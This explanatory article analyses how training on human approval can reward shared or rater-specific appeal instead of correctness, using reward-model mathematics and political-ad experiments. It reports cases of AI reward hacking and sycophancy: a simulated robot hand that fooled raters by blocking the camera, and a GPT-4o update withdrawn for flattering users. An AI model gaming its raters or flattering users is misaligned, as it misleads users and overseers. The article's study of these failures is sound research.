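# Does training on human approval teach AI models to persuade particular raters rather than to be right?

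## Training on human approval and what it can reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. A person, called the rater, compares two answers to the same request and picks the one they think is better. Developers collect thousands of these choices, fit a scoring model to them, and adjust the AI model so that its answers score higher. The makers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use this method or close variants.

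In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily specify. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a rater's time. Writing a scoring rule by hand took two hours and gave a clumsier flip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on the method, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no answer key, but people can say which poem they like better.

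Training on human approval rewards whichever answer raters choose. They may choose an answer because it is right, because it has a feature that pleases almost everyone, such as a tidy layout, or because it suits those particular raters.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, which most later systems follow. First, contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers then trained a reward model on these pairs. A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.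 Third, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(rater picks A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

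Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.1 and answer B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1.1, so the formula predicts that raters will pick A 75% of the time. If raters actually pick A in 90 comparisons out of 100, fitting the model to the data pushes the gap towards 2.2, where the prediction is 90%. Scores of 102.1 and 101.0 would predict the same choices as 2.1 and 1.0, because only the gap matters, so the score has no zero point. Since the scores are fitted to how often raters chose one answer over another, they are connected to truth only through those choices.

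The record is also an estimate, and it is least reliable for answers unlike those that raters have compared. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to the version from the first step. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which training pushed too hard on the score. The paper covers chat characters built at Meta for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. By the reward model's scores, the twelfth version beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. In a live test, however, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

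Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that this method is based on the same formula, so most of what follows applies to it too.

### The robot hand

An early failure of the method occurred in a task without language, when OpenAI's researchers were training a simulated robot to grasp an object. Raters in these experiments watched clips one to two seconds long and typically answered within three to five seconds. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters, and their approval went into the reward.

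The training rewarded movements that looked like grasping from one fixed camera, and this movement did, which explains the behavior without assuming a plan to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which let raters judge depth.

The trick would also have worked on any other rater, because anyone looking through that camera would have seen the same thing. Replacing the raters, or hiring a hundred more, would not have helped.

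### Three ways to win a comparison

Suppose a user asks a model a question with a definite answer: if a bus fare went from $2.00 to $2.50, by what percentage did it rise? The model could give any of these answers.

- "25 per cent." This is right, and it is all the answer contains. It wins with raters who do the sum.
- A heading, two numbered steps and a friendly closing line, which divide the 50 cents by the new fare instead of the old one and arrive at 20 per cent. This wins with nearly every rater who does not check.
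- "20 per cent, and as usual it lands on people who can't afford a car." The arithmetic is just as wrong and the layout is plain. It wins with raters who share the grievance and irritates raters who think passengers should pay more of the cost.

The bare "25 per cent" wins because it is correct. The neat layout is an example of shared appeal, which raises an answer's rating among nearly all raters without making it more correct. The remark about cars is an example of rater-specific appeal, which raises the rating among only some raters. Real answers combine all three, and either kind of appeal can be honest. A clear layout helps most readers, and a beginner and an engineer may rightly want different explanations of the same thing.

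Both kinds of appeal appear in developers' training data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven collections of human comparisons after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. They used a small neural network to find features that differed between paired answers, had a language model describe each feature, and estimated how much it changed an answer's odds of winning, controlling for length. Two features predicted a win across the collections: answering directly and on topic, and using structured formatting instead of plain paragraphs. In votes from Chat Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 points higher.

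Other features helped in one collection and hurt in another. Reddit users favoured slang and jokes, which raters in two collections of chatbot conversations disfavoured. Chat Arena voters strongly disfavoured refusals, while raters in one of those two collections preferred a refusal when the request was violent or illegal. Differences between raters may not explain all of this, since the collections also differ in their prompts, their instructions and how the answers were produced. Movva and colleagues also note that their features correlate with choices and may not cause them. Still, the pattern is consistent with some features appealing to most people and others only to a particular group.

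How much a response's appeal affects its reward depends on the task. The goldfish poems have no correct answer, so raters can judge them only on appeal. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check many answers, so developers can reward correct ones without asking a rater. The difficult cases are in between, where an answer can be wrong but the rater lacks the time or knowledge to notice.

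Ratings also contain noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often make a judgement on the spot without holding any stable preference, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Two raters may disagree because their tastes differ or because one of them would have answered differently an hour later. Estimates of rater-specific appeal need to separate these causes, because a model can learn to target only lasting differences in taste.

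### One score for the whole pool

The Bradley-Terry formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater. Developers combine the comparisons from the whole rater pool (everyone whose ratings go into one training run) and fit one reward model to them. Liu and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that every rater's choices follow the same probabilities. The reward model's input is the prompt and the answer, and the language model's is the prompt, so neither gets information about who will judge.

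In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, and the rater's identity is a leading example. They proved that, given unlimited data on all pairs, a score fitted to pooled ratings ranks answers by their Borda count. This measure from voting theory is an answer's average probability of beating the other answers, taken over the whole pool.

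Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college applications and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of customers are richer and each customer votes for the content they find more useful, information about the grant loses four comparisons in five and scores about 1.4 points lower, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The score would be the same whether the other 20% needed the information to afford college or were only mildly curious, because a comparison records which answer won, not how much it mattered.

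Pooling also hides whether a model could gain approval by tailoring its answers to particular raters. In the earlier example, answer A wins 75% of its comparisons with B. This could be because three quarters of the raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, or because every rater wavers and picks A three times in four. The reward model ends up with the same gap of 1.1 in both cases. If the raters fall into two fixed camps, a model that could tell them apart would raise its approval from 75% to 100% by giving each camp its favourite, but it would gain nothing if every rater wavers. In practice, the reward model's score can be a poor guide even to how divided the raters are. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models put the winning answer about as far ahead when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

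The standard method gives a model little means of tailoring its answers to individual raters. It can still train a model towards the tastes of the pool as a whole, which other people may not share. Ouyang and colleagues checked on a small scale whether reward models could predict the choices of new raters. They divided their contractors into five groups, fitted reward models to four groups at a time and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of the people left out, against 72.4% for people whose ratings had been used in the fitting. The small drop suggests that most of what the reward models had learned was common to all the groups. But the contractors were fairly uniform, since they had all passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

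### When the prompt reveals the judge

How much a model can learn about its rater depends on who wrote the prompt. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and they mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had written. A prompt that opens with "as a lifelong union member" describes the customer, but the answer could be scored by any contractor in the pool. Flattering the union member would raise the score only if contractors thought the customer would want it, which is possible, since Ouyang and colleagues told them to infer what the customer intended. Even then, the model would be appealing to the contractors' idea of a union member.

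When users rate answers to their own prompts, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up, the prompt can contain clues about the rater. The reward model still receives no name, but it can learn from the text alone that people who write in a certain way, or mention certain opinions, tend to approve of certain answers. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users to its reward signals, among other changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and that it probably contributed to the sycophancy (flattery and agreement at the cost of accuracy) that made the company withdraw the update within days.

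Pay does not really separate the two arrangements. The annotators for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were paid, but they were told to follow only their personal opinion, and they judged answers first to set prompts and then to prompts of their own. Meta's paid annotators judged some of other people's conversations and some that they were holding themselves. Meta also fitted models to users' behaviour, but Nie and colleagues found those signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept the annotators' comparisons as the main reward and used only two user signals, thumbs-up clicks and whether the person kept chatting, to help select training examples.

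If a model knew who was judging, it might win extra approval by giving different raters different answers. The tailoring gain is how much more approval this would earn than giving all of them the best single answer. It depends mainly on how closely the answers that work on one group match those that work on another, and a simple formula relates the gain to that similarity.

A small gain from tailoring answers to particular raters would not necessarily mean that models trained on approval learn to tell the truth. They could still be rewarded for whatever appeals to raters in general, and the robot hand won approval that way alone. Whether they learn to tell the truth depends on how often a wrong answer that appeals to nearly everyone beats a right one, and on whether raters can notice the error.

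## A formula for the gain from tailoring to raters

The formula comes from a simple statistical model, which is an illustration and not a published result, though each step in it is standard.

### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The language model does not change, and a larger n optimizes more strongly for the reward model's score.

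Suppose the scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The best of n answers then scores m(n)·σ above the average answer, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates. Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

In this integral, φ is the density of that distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest of n draws, which is twice m(n). Halving its figures gives m(2) = 0.56, m(10) = 1.54 and m(100) = 2.51. Going from ten answers to a hundred raises m(n) by about one standard deviation.

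### The variance split

Now divide the raters into many groups of equal size. The score of answer i in group g is

score(i, g) = a(i) + b(i, g)

The term a(i) is the part that all groups share, and its variance across answers is S. The term b(i, g) is what group g adds or subtracts because of its own tastes, and its variance is H. All the a and b terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. In the bus-fare example, the neat layout raises a, while the remark about people who can't afford a car raises b in some groups and lowers it in others.

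Two groups' scores for the same answer have only a in common, so their covariance is S. Each group's scores have variance S + H. The cross-group correlation is therefore

ρ = S / (S + H)

If the model must give everyone the same answer, its best choice is the one with the highest average score across groups. With many groups the b terms cancel in that average and leave a, whose standard deviation is √S. The gain over a random answer is m(n)·√S. If the model knows every group's tastes exactly, it can give each group the answer with the highest a + b, and the gain is m(n)·√(S + H). Dividing the second gain by the first and subtracting 1 gives

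proportional tailoring gain = √((S + H)/S) − 1 = 1/√ρ − 1

At ρ = 0.9 the gain is 5.4%, and at ρ = 0.5 it is 41%. These are percentages of the improvement over a random answer, not of approval itself, because the scores have no zero point. With only two groups, the best single answer can partly suit both, so the gain at ρ = 0.5 drops from 41% to 15%.

Plant breeders, who select varieties in trial fields for farmers to grow elsewhere, use the same arithmetic. *Extending the breeder's equation to take aim at the target population* (Cooper, Powell and colleagues, 2023) gives the expected gain on farms as the product of four terms: the strength of selection, the accuracy of prediction, the correlation between trials and farms, and the standard deviation of genetic merit on farms. In the paper's Australian wheat data, the correlation was 0.70. Similarly, when a model picks an answer for one group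 of raters and another group reads it, the second group gets a fraction ρ of the first group's gain.

### Partial knowledge of the rater

A model rarely knows its rater's tastes exactly. Suppose it can predict a fraction q of the variance in the group part, perhaps from clues in the prompt. It then selects on a plus the predictable part of b, which together have variance S + qH. The unpredictable part averages out to zero among the chosen answers, so

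proportional tailoring gain = √(1 + q(1 − ρ)/ρ) − 1

| Cross-group correlation | Full knowledge (q = 1) | Half (q = 0.5) | A tenth (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.9 | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| ρ = 0.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 41.4% | 22.5% | 4.9% |

A model with q = 0.1 makes predictions that correlate at 0.32 with the group's actual tastes, but it gets only about an eighth of the possible gain at ρ = 0.5.

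Learning each group's tastes also takes data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were simply proportional to that quantity, each group would lose about 10% of its gain when a developer split 300,000 comparisons between ten groups and fitted a separate reward model to each. That loss is more than perfect tailoring could add at ρ = 0.9. A developer could reduce it by learning the shared part of raters' tastes from everyone's ratings and only the group-specific part separately.

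### Harder optimization

If the total variance S + H is 1 and ρ = 0.9, raising n from 10 to 100 increases the gain from 1.46 to 2.38 for the best single answer and from 1.54 to 2.51 for tailored answers. The difference grows from 0.08 to 0.13 but stays at 5.4% of the single-answer gain, because m(n) cancels out of the ratio. If these are scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.13 means that raters would pick the tailored answer over the best single answer about 53% of the time. At ρ = 0.5 and n = 100, the difference is 0.73, and raters would pick the tailored answer about 68% of the time.

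Reinforcement learning changes the language model instead of choosing among its answers, but the result is similar. KL divergence measures how far training has moved a model from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed scores, a model at KL divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K). This limit applies to both best-of-n selection and exponential tilting, an idealized form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. Tailoring raises σ from √S to √(S + H), so the limit rises by the same proportion as before.

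That comparison holds K fixed. Developers often fix a penalty per unit of KL divergence instead, and a model with more to gain then moves further from its starting point. Under exponential tilting with a fixed penalty, the gain scales with the variance rather than the standard deviation, and the proportional tailoring gain becomes 1/ρ − 1, which is 11% at ρ = 0.9 and 100% at ρ = 0.5. Lowering the penalty still raises the absolute gain without changing the proportional gain.

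### Correctness and shared appeal

The shared part of the score contains both correctness and shared appeal. If the two are independent, S is the sum of their variances, and ρ depends only on that sum.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when a score is the sum of two independent normal parts, selection improves each in proportion to its variance. With ρ = 0.9 and n = 100 as before, the best single answer gains 2.38. If correctness has variance 0.8 and shared appeal 0.1, then 2.11 of that gain is in correctness. If the variances are swapped, only 0.26 is in correctness, and the rest is in shared appeal, such as tidy headings and a confident tone. The tailoring gain is 5.4% in both cases, so a small tailoring gain doesn't show whether training is rewarding correctness.

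In this model, tailoring makes answers less correct because they are selected partly for the group's tastes. With full knowledge of those tastes, the gain in correctness is 5% lower than without tailoring at ρ = 0.9 and 29% lower at ρ = 0.5.

Correctness and appeal may not be independent. A careful writer's answer may be both clearer and more accurate, in which case selecting for appeal also helps correctness. But when a user states a false belief, the agreeable answer is the wrong one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that best-of-n selection makes a trait more common exactly when the trait has a positive covariance with Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The quantity Uⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero for all but the top-scoring answers.

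In the normal model, selection makes answers less correct when the correlation between correctness and shared appeal is below −(standard deviation of correctness)/(standard deviation of appeal). If the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of correctness, the threshold is −0.5. Below the threshold, optimizing harder raises approval but lowers correctness. Shapira and colleagues also point out that the effect nearly disappears when a model gives the right answer almost regardless of what the user believes, because there are few wrong answers to select.

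### Over-optimizing a reward model

So far the score has stood for the raters' actual judgment. A reward model only estimates that judgment, and strong optimization exploits its errors. Gao and colleagues measured the effect using a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. This loss of true reward from optimizing an estimate of it too hard is called over-optimization.

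For best-of-n selection, the true score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall in the true score, because with such errors it would keep rising, only more slowly than the estimate. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

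Accuracy can also fall when wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 against 1.3 for wrong answers. At small n, selection helps because right answers have the higher average. By their approximation, the best wrong answer scores as high as the best right one at n = exp(1²/(2 × 0.3²)), or about 260, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero.

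Over-optimization, as Gao and colleagues use the term, is a gap between the reward model and the raters, which more data and larger reward models narrowed in their experiments. Shared appeal is a gap between the raters and the truth, so even a perfect reward model would reproduce it. Gao and colleagues call this second gap the main limitation of their work, because their set-up treats the large model's score as the truth.

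### Tails, ceilings and persuadable people

Best-of-n selection depends on the highest scores, where real distributions are most likely to depart from the normal curve. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out how the distribution of a reward model's errors affects the true quality of the selected answer. If the errors are normal, quality keeps improving as n grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, where extreme values are more common, quality levels off. If they are heavy-tailed, with huge values more common still, quality returns to that of a random answer.

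The same reasoning applies to the group part of the score. If each group rates a few answers very highly, H has a heavy tail, and the tailoring gain makes up a growing share of the total gain as n rises. The share shrinks if the rare, highly rated answers appeal to every group.

Some evidence supports the normal curve for ordinary reward scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model and found a roughly normal distribution with a longer tail on the low side. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on mathematics, science, coding and other tasks with checkable answers. They found that too large an n rarely harmed accuracy, and all the failures were in coding. Neither study separated the tastes of different raters, so the shape of the group part is still an assumption.

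A ceiling on ratings reduces the gain from tailoring. If 90% of raters already give the best single answer a thumbs-up, perfect tailoring can add at most 10 percentage points, however strongly the remaining raters would prefer something else. Harder optimization then shrinks tailoring's share of the total gain, because the best single answer also gets closer to the ceiling.

Differences in how persuadable people are can lead an analyst to overestimate the gain from tailoring. Suppose half the groups react half as strongly as average to every answer, and the other half react one and a half times as strongly. An analyst who included all the differences between groups in H would get ρ = 0.8 and predict a 12% gain. The real gain is zero, because the same answer is best for everyone. The correlation between the groups' scores is 1, and using that value for ρ gives the correct prediction.

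The opposite mistake is to overlook the few groups with strong tastes of their own. Suppose S is 0.9 and 5% of groups have a group part with variance 2, while the rest have none. The average H is 0.1, as in the earlier example with ρ = 0.9. The average tailoring gain is 4.0%, but the gain for the 5% with a group part is 80%.

To use the formula, researchers also have to estimate ρ. They can't do this from pooled comparisons, so they need separate ratings from each group, and they have to correct for noise. If ρ is really 0.9 but a fifth of the variance in each group's measured scores is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.72, and the formula would give a tailoring gain of 18% instead of 5.4%.

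## How much a message's effect differs between people

Political campaigns, like a model answering many raters, can either show everyone the message that works best on average or show different messages to different people. Political scientists have tested hundreds of campaign messages, usually recording each participant's party, age and gender. Their experiments provide evidence about ρ, the correlation between messages' effects on one group and their effects on another.

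### Measuring the effect of a message

In a message test, a computer randomly assigns some people to see a message and others to see something irrelevant, called a placebo. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the message's average effect. Researchers can't observe the effect on a single person, who either saw the message or didn't, so they study differences between people by comparing average effects in subgroups, such as Democrats and Republicans.

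These estimates are noisy. Suppose 1,000 people take part, half of them watch an ad, and about half of all participants support the candidate. The estimated effect of the ad has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 50 × √(2/500), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the ad really adds 1 point of support, most estimates will fall between −5 and +7. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 1 point at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 39,000 people in each group.

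Differences between groups are even harder to detect. Splitting the 1,000 people evenly by party raises the standard error for each party to 4.5 points, and the difference between the two parties' effects has a standard error of 6.3 points, twice the original. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting a gap between parties as large as the average effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself. Detecting a gap half that size takes sixteen times the sample, or about 630,000 people on each side of the experiment here. Asking people about their party and opinions beforehand reduces all these numbers, because the answers explain much of the variation in support, but the ratios stay the same.

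Testing many ads partly solves the problem, because researchers can learn how much the ads' effects vary without knowing which ad is best. Suppose the estimates for a large set of ads have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and each has a standard error of 3.2. Most of the spread is chance, and the true effects have a standard deviation of √(3.4² − 3.2²), or about 1.1 points. Random-effects meta-analysis, the standard method in this field, uses this subtraction. To estimate ρ, researchers also need each ad's effect in each group. Chance errors in separate groups of people are unrelated, so the covariance between two groups' estimates across ads gives S, the shared variance in the formula.

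### One election, 59 experiments

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, the survey firm YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, who watched either current campaign ads or an ad for car insurance. On average, a campaign ad moved people's rating of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

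After allowing for chance, the average effects in the 59 experiments had a standard deviation of 0.07 scale points for the candidate's rating and 2 percentage points for vote intention. The researchers also estimated effects separately by party and by whether people lived in a battleground state. Across these subgroups and ads, the standard deviation was 0.15 scale points for the rating and 2 percentage points for vote intention.

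Coppock and colleagues conclude that an ad's effectiveness does not vary greatly from person to person. That is fair in absolute terms, since an effect two standard deviations above the average would move a candidate's rating by only about a third of a point. But the gain from tailoring depends on how large the differences are relative to the average effect, and the standard deviation of 0.15 is three times that average.

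These figures allow only a rough estimate of ρ. The variance of the ads' average effects is an upper estimate of S, and the variance of the subgroup effects estimates S + H. For candidate ratings the ratio is 0.07²/0.15², so ρ would be at most 0.22. For vote intention the two standard deviations are equal, which would put ρ near 1. All four standard deviations are rounded and imprecise, so the experiments are compatible with almost any positive value of ρ.

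The formal tests are not decisive either. For candidate ratings, they clearly rejected the hypothesis that every subgroup effect was the same (p = 0.0002). For vote intention, *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the published p-value from 0.96, which would mean no sign of any difference, to 0.0961. There was also some evidence that ads work better on the sponsor's own side. Ads favouring Democratic candidates moved Democrats' ratings by 0.106 points, while ads favouring Republican candidates moved them by −0.026, but Republicans responded about equally to both.

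The weekly results also show how published research could exaggerate differences in effects. Only four of the estimated effects on candidate ratings were statistically significant, three negative and one positive. If journals had published only those four, readers would have seen large effects in opposite directions and might have looked for an explanation in the audience or the content of the ads.

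### Some ads work better than others

Campaigns' own tests measure the differences between ads more precisely. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 video ads and about 500,000 people. They had data from every eligible experiment, whatever its result, so selective publication could not distort their findings.

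In the 2018 races, the average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. In 2020, the average was 1.2 points for races below the presidency, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.8 points for the presidential race, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Across the archive, the standard deviation was about half the average effect, so an ad 50% better than average was not unusual.

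Hewitt and colleagues tested the features that scholars and campaign professionals think make ads persuasive, such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger, new facts or an ordinary person as the speaker. Research assistants coded each ad for these features. Almost none consistently predicted how persuasive an ad was. The most consistent predictor was how "pushy" an ad was. Pushier ads had larger effects on candidates' favourability in both sets of 2020 races, but pushiness did not reliably predict effects on vote choice. Together, the main features explained between none and about a third of the variation in effects, depending on the election and the outcome measured.

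Testing ads was therefore worth a lot to a campaign that could afford it. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that paid $15,000 to make each ad and $2.50 for each test participant. Without testing, these campaigns would win one vote for every $200 of advertising. A campaign with $5 million would do best to spend more than 10% of its budget on making and testing ads. It would then win about 15,200 votes more than the 25,000 it would have won with untested ads. This estimate assumes that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between a survey and real life, which nobody has properly tested.

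All of that gain comes from showing everyone the same well-chosen ad. Hewitt and colleagues repeated the analysis by party and gender and found broadly similar results, with somewhat larger effects among independents. But two groups can have the same average effect and the same spread between ads while responding most to different ads, so this similarity does not show that ρ is high.

### Parallel persuasion

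Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people who disagree about politics respond to new information in the same direction and by about the same amount. For example, an argument for more immigration makes both supporters and opponents of immigration slightly more favourable to it. He calls this persuasion in parallel because a graph of the two groups' opinions shows lines that are far apart but have nearly the same slope.

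In one of Coppock's examples, he and two colleagues gave some people an opinion article by Senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat income tax, then asked everyone, including those who hadn't received it, to rate the idea on a seven-point scale. In an online sample of 860 people, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In a sample of 518 policy professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. The professionals in the two parties started about 2.5 points apart, so their opinions differed far more than the article's effect on them did.

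Coppock accepts that the strong form of his hypothesis, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false. The Republicans in the online sample moved about twice as far as the Democrats. The weak form is that information does not push some people towards a view and others away from it, and none of the experiments in his book found such a backlash. He also argues that earlier researchers mistook dislike of a message for failure to be persuaded by it. If he is right, groups may differ more in how they rate messages than in how far the messages move them.

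Neither form determines ρ. Suppose three messages move Democrats by 2, 3 and 4 points and Republicans by 4, 3 and 2. Each message persuades both parties, and its effects on them differ by at most 2 points, but the parties rank the messages in opposite orders, so ρ is −1. Showing everyone the same message gains 3 points on average, whichever message is used, while showing each party its most effective message gains 4, a third more.

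Coppock makes an exception for group cues, which tell people where a group stands. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. ρ would be low or negative for messages that work mainly through such cues, but could be high for messages that work through shared facts and arguments. Many real messages contain both, including the flat-tax article, which named its author as a Republican.

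Other researchers object that averages can hide opposite responses. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, a 2026 paper, points to a large field experiment in which social media ads had no average effect on turnout but different effects on different subgroups. Survey experiments often give similar average results in national samples and in samples of easily recruited volunteers, but this does not rule out opposite responses either. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, consider whether the averages are similar because people respond alike or because they respond differently in ways unrelated to who volunteers.

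### Targeted ads against the best single ad

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) directly measured the benefit of tailoring in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They prepared video ads for two policies, the US Citizenship Act (a 2021 immigration bill) and a universal basic income. According to the MIT News article *Study*, the main experiment had two phases.

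1. More than 23,000 people each watched one of the ads or, in the control group, read basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to find the ad with the largest average effect. They also trained a machine learning model to predict which ad would work best on a person with given characteristics.
2. More than 5,000 other people took part in the comparison. The control group again saw only the basic information. The rest saw the best single ad from the first phase, an ad picked at random, or the ad that the model chose for them. The model used between one and four characteristics, such as party, ideology, age and moral values.

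When the model used one characteristic, the targeted ads were about 70% more effective than the best single ad. They also beat the randomly chosen ads. The 70% reflects the tailoring gain rather than the benefit of testing ads in general, because the comparison is with the best single ad. Adding more characteristics, up to four, brought no further advantage.

The advantage differed substantially between the two policies, so 70% describes neither well. It was smaller still in a second experiment, which covered a less common situation than trying to persuade people on a single issue. Chance can also strongly affect a percentage like this. Suppose 1,250 people saw each kind of ad and their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. If the best single ad moved opinion by 3 points and the targeted ads moved it by 5.1, the advantage would be 70%, but the 2.1-point gap would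 have a standard error of 1 point.

Extra characteristics may not have helped because one characteristic already captured most of the lasting differences in how people responded, or because there were further differences that the model had too little data to learn. If 500 people watch an ad and the researchers divide them by four yes-or-no characteristics, each of the 16 groups has about 31 people. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, the average answer in each group has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than most of the effects. Either way, the result does not show that people in the same party respond alike.

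### Small effects and large percentages

An ad's effect can be small, and differ little between groups, while tailoring still brings a large proportional gain. The percentage also depends on the baseline. The formula 1/√ρ − 1 measures gains from a randomly chosen message, but Tappin and colleagues measured effects against a control group that saw no ad. If the average message has effect μ, the best single message out of n has effect μ + m(n)·√S, and the tailored messages have an average effect of μ + m(n)·√(S + H). The gain is then

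proportional gain over no message = m(n)·(√(S + H) − √S) / (μ + m(n)·√S)

Suppose the average ad moves opinion by 1 point and the ads' average effects have a standard deviation of 0.51 points, the ratio that Hewitt and colleagues found. The formula gives the following results for ten ads and many equal groups when every effect is known exactly.

| Cross-group correlation | Standard deviation of the group part, in points | Effect of best single ad | Effect of tailored ads | Gain |
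|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.9 | 0.17 | 1.79 | 1.83 | 2% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 18% |
| ρ = 0.15 | 1.21 | 1.79 | 3.03 | 70% |

In the last row, where tailoring raises the effect by 70%, it adds only about 1.2 points out of 100. An experiment with a few thousand people could easily miss the group differences behind that gain. In every row, choosing the best single ad adds 0.79 points to the effect of an average one, which is more than tailoring adds at ρ = 0.5 or above. Stafford makes a similar point in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* about an experiment with personalized ads, where the ads' effects differed by far more than personalization added.

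A gain of 70% is hard to reconcile with a high ρ. If the one characteristic divided people into two equal groups, the model would allow a gain above 41% only if ρ were negative, because one ad can partly suit both groups. With three equal groups, ρ would have to be about zero or lower. Perhaps the ads for one policy contained strong group cues that won over one side and put off the other, or chance may have inflated the estimate. The weaker results for the other policy and in the second experiment are a reason not to treat 70% as typical.

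### Evidence on how groups rank messages

Estimating ρ directly requires many messages with the same goal, each tested on large samples of every group. Most collections of experiments do not meet this condition. Coppock's book, for instance, combines experiments on subjects from free trade to drone strikes. Across such a mixture, the effects on two groups could correlate strongly just because people are easier to persuade on some subjects than on others, even if different arguments on each subject worked best for each group.

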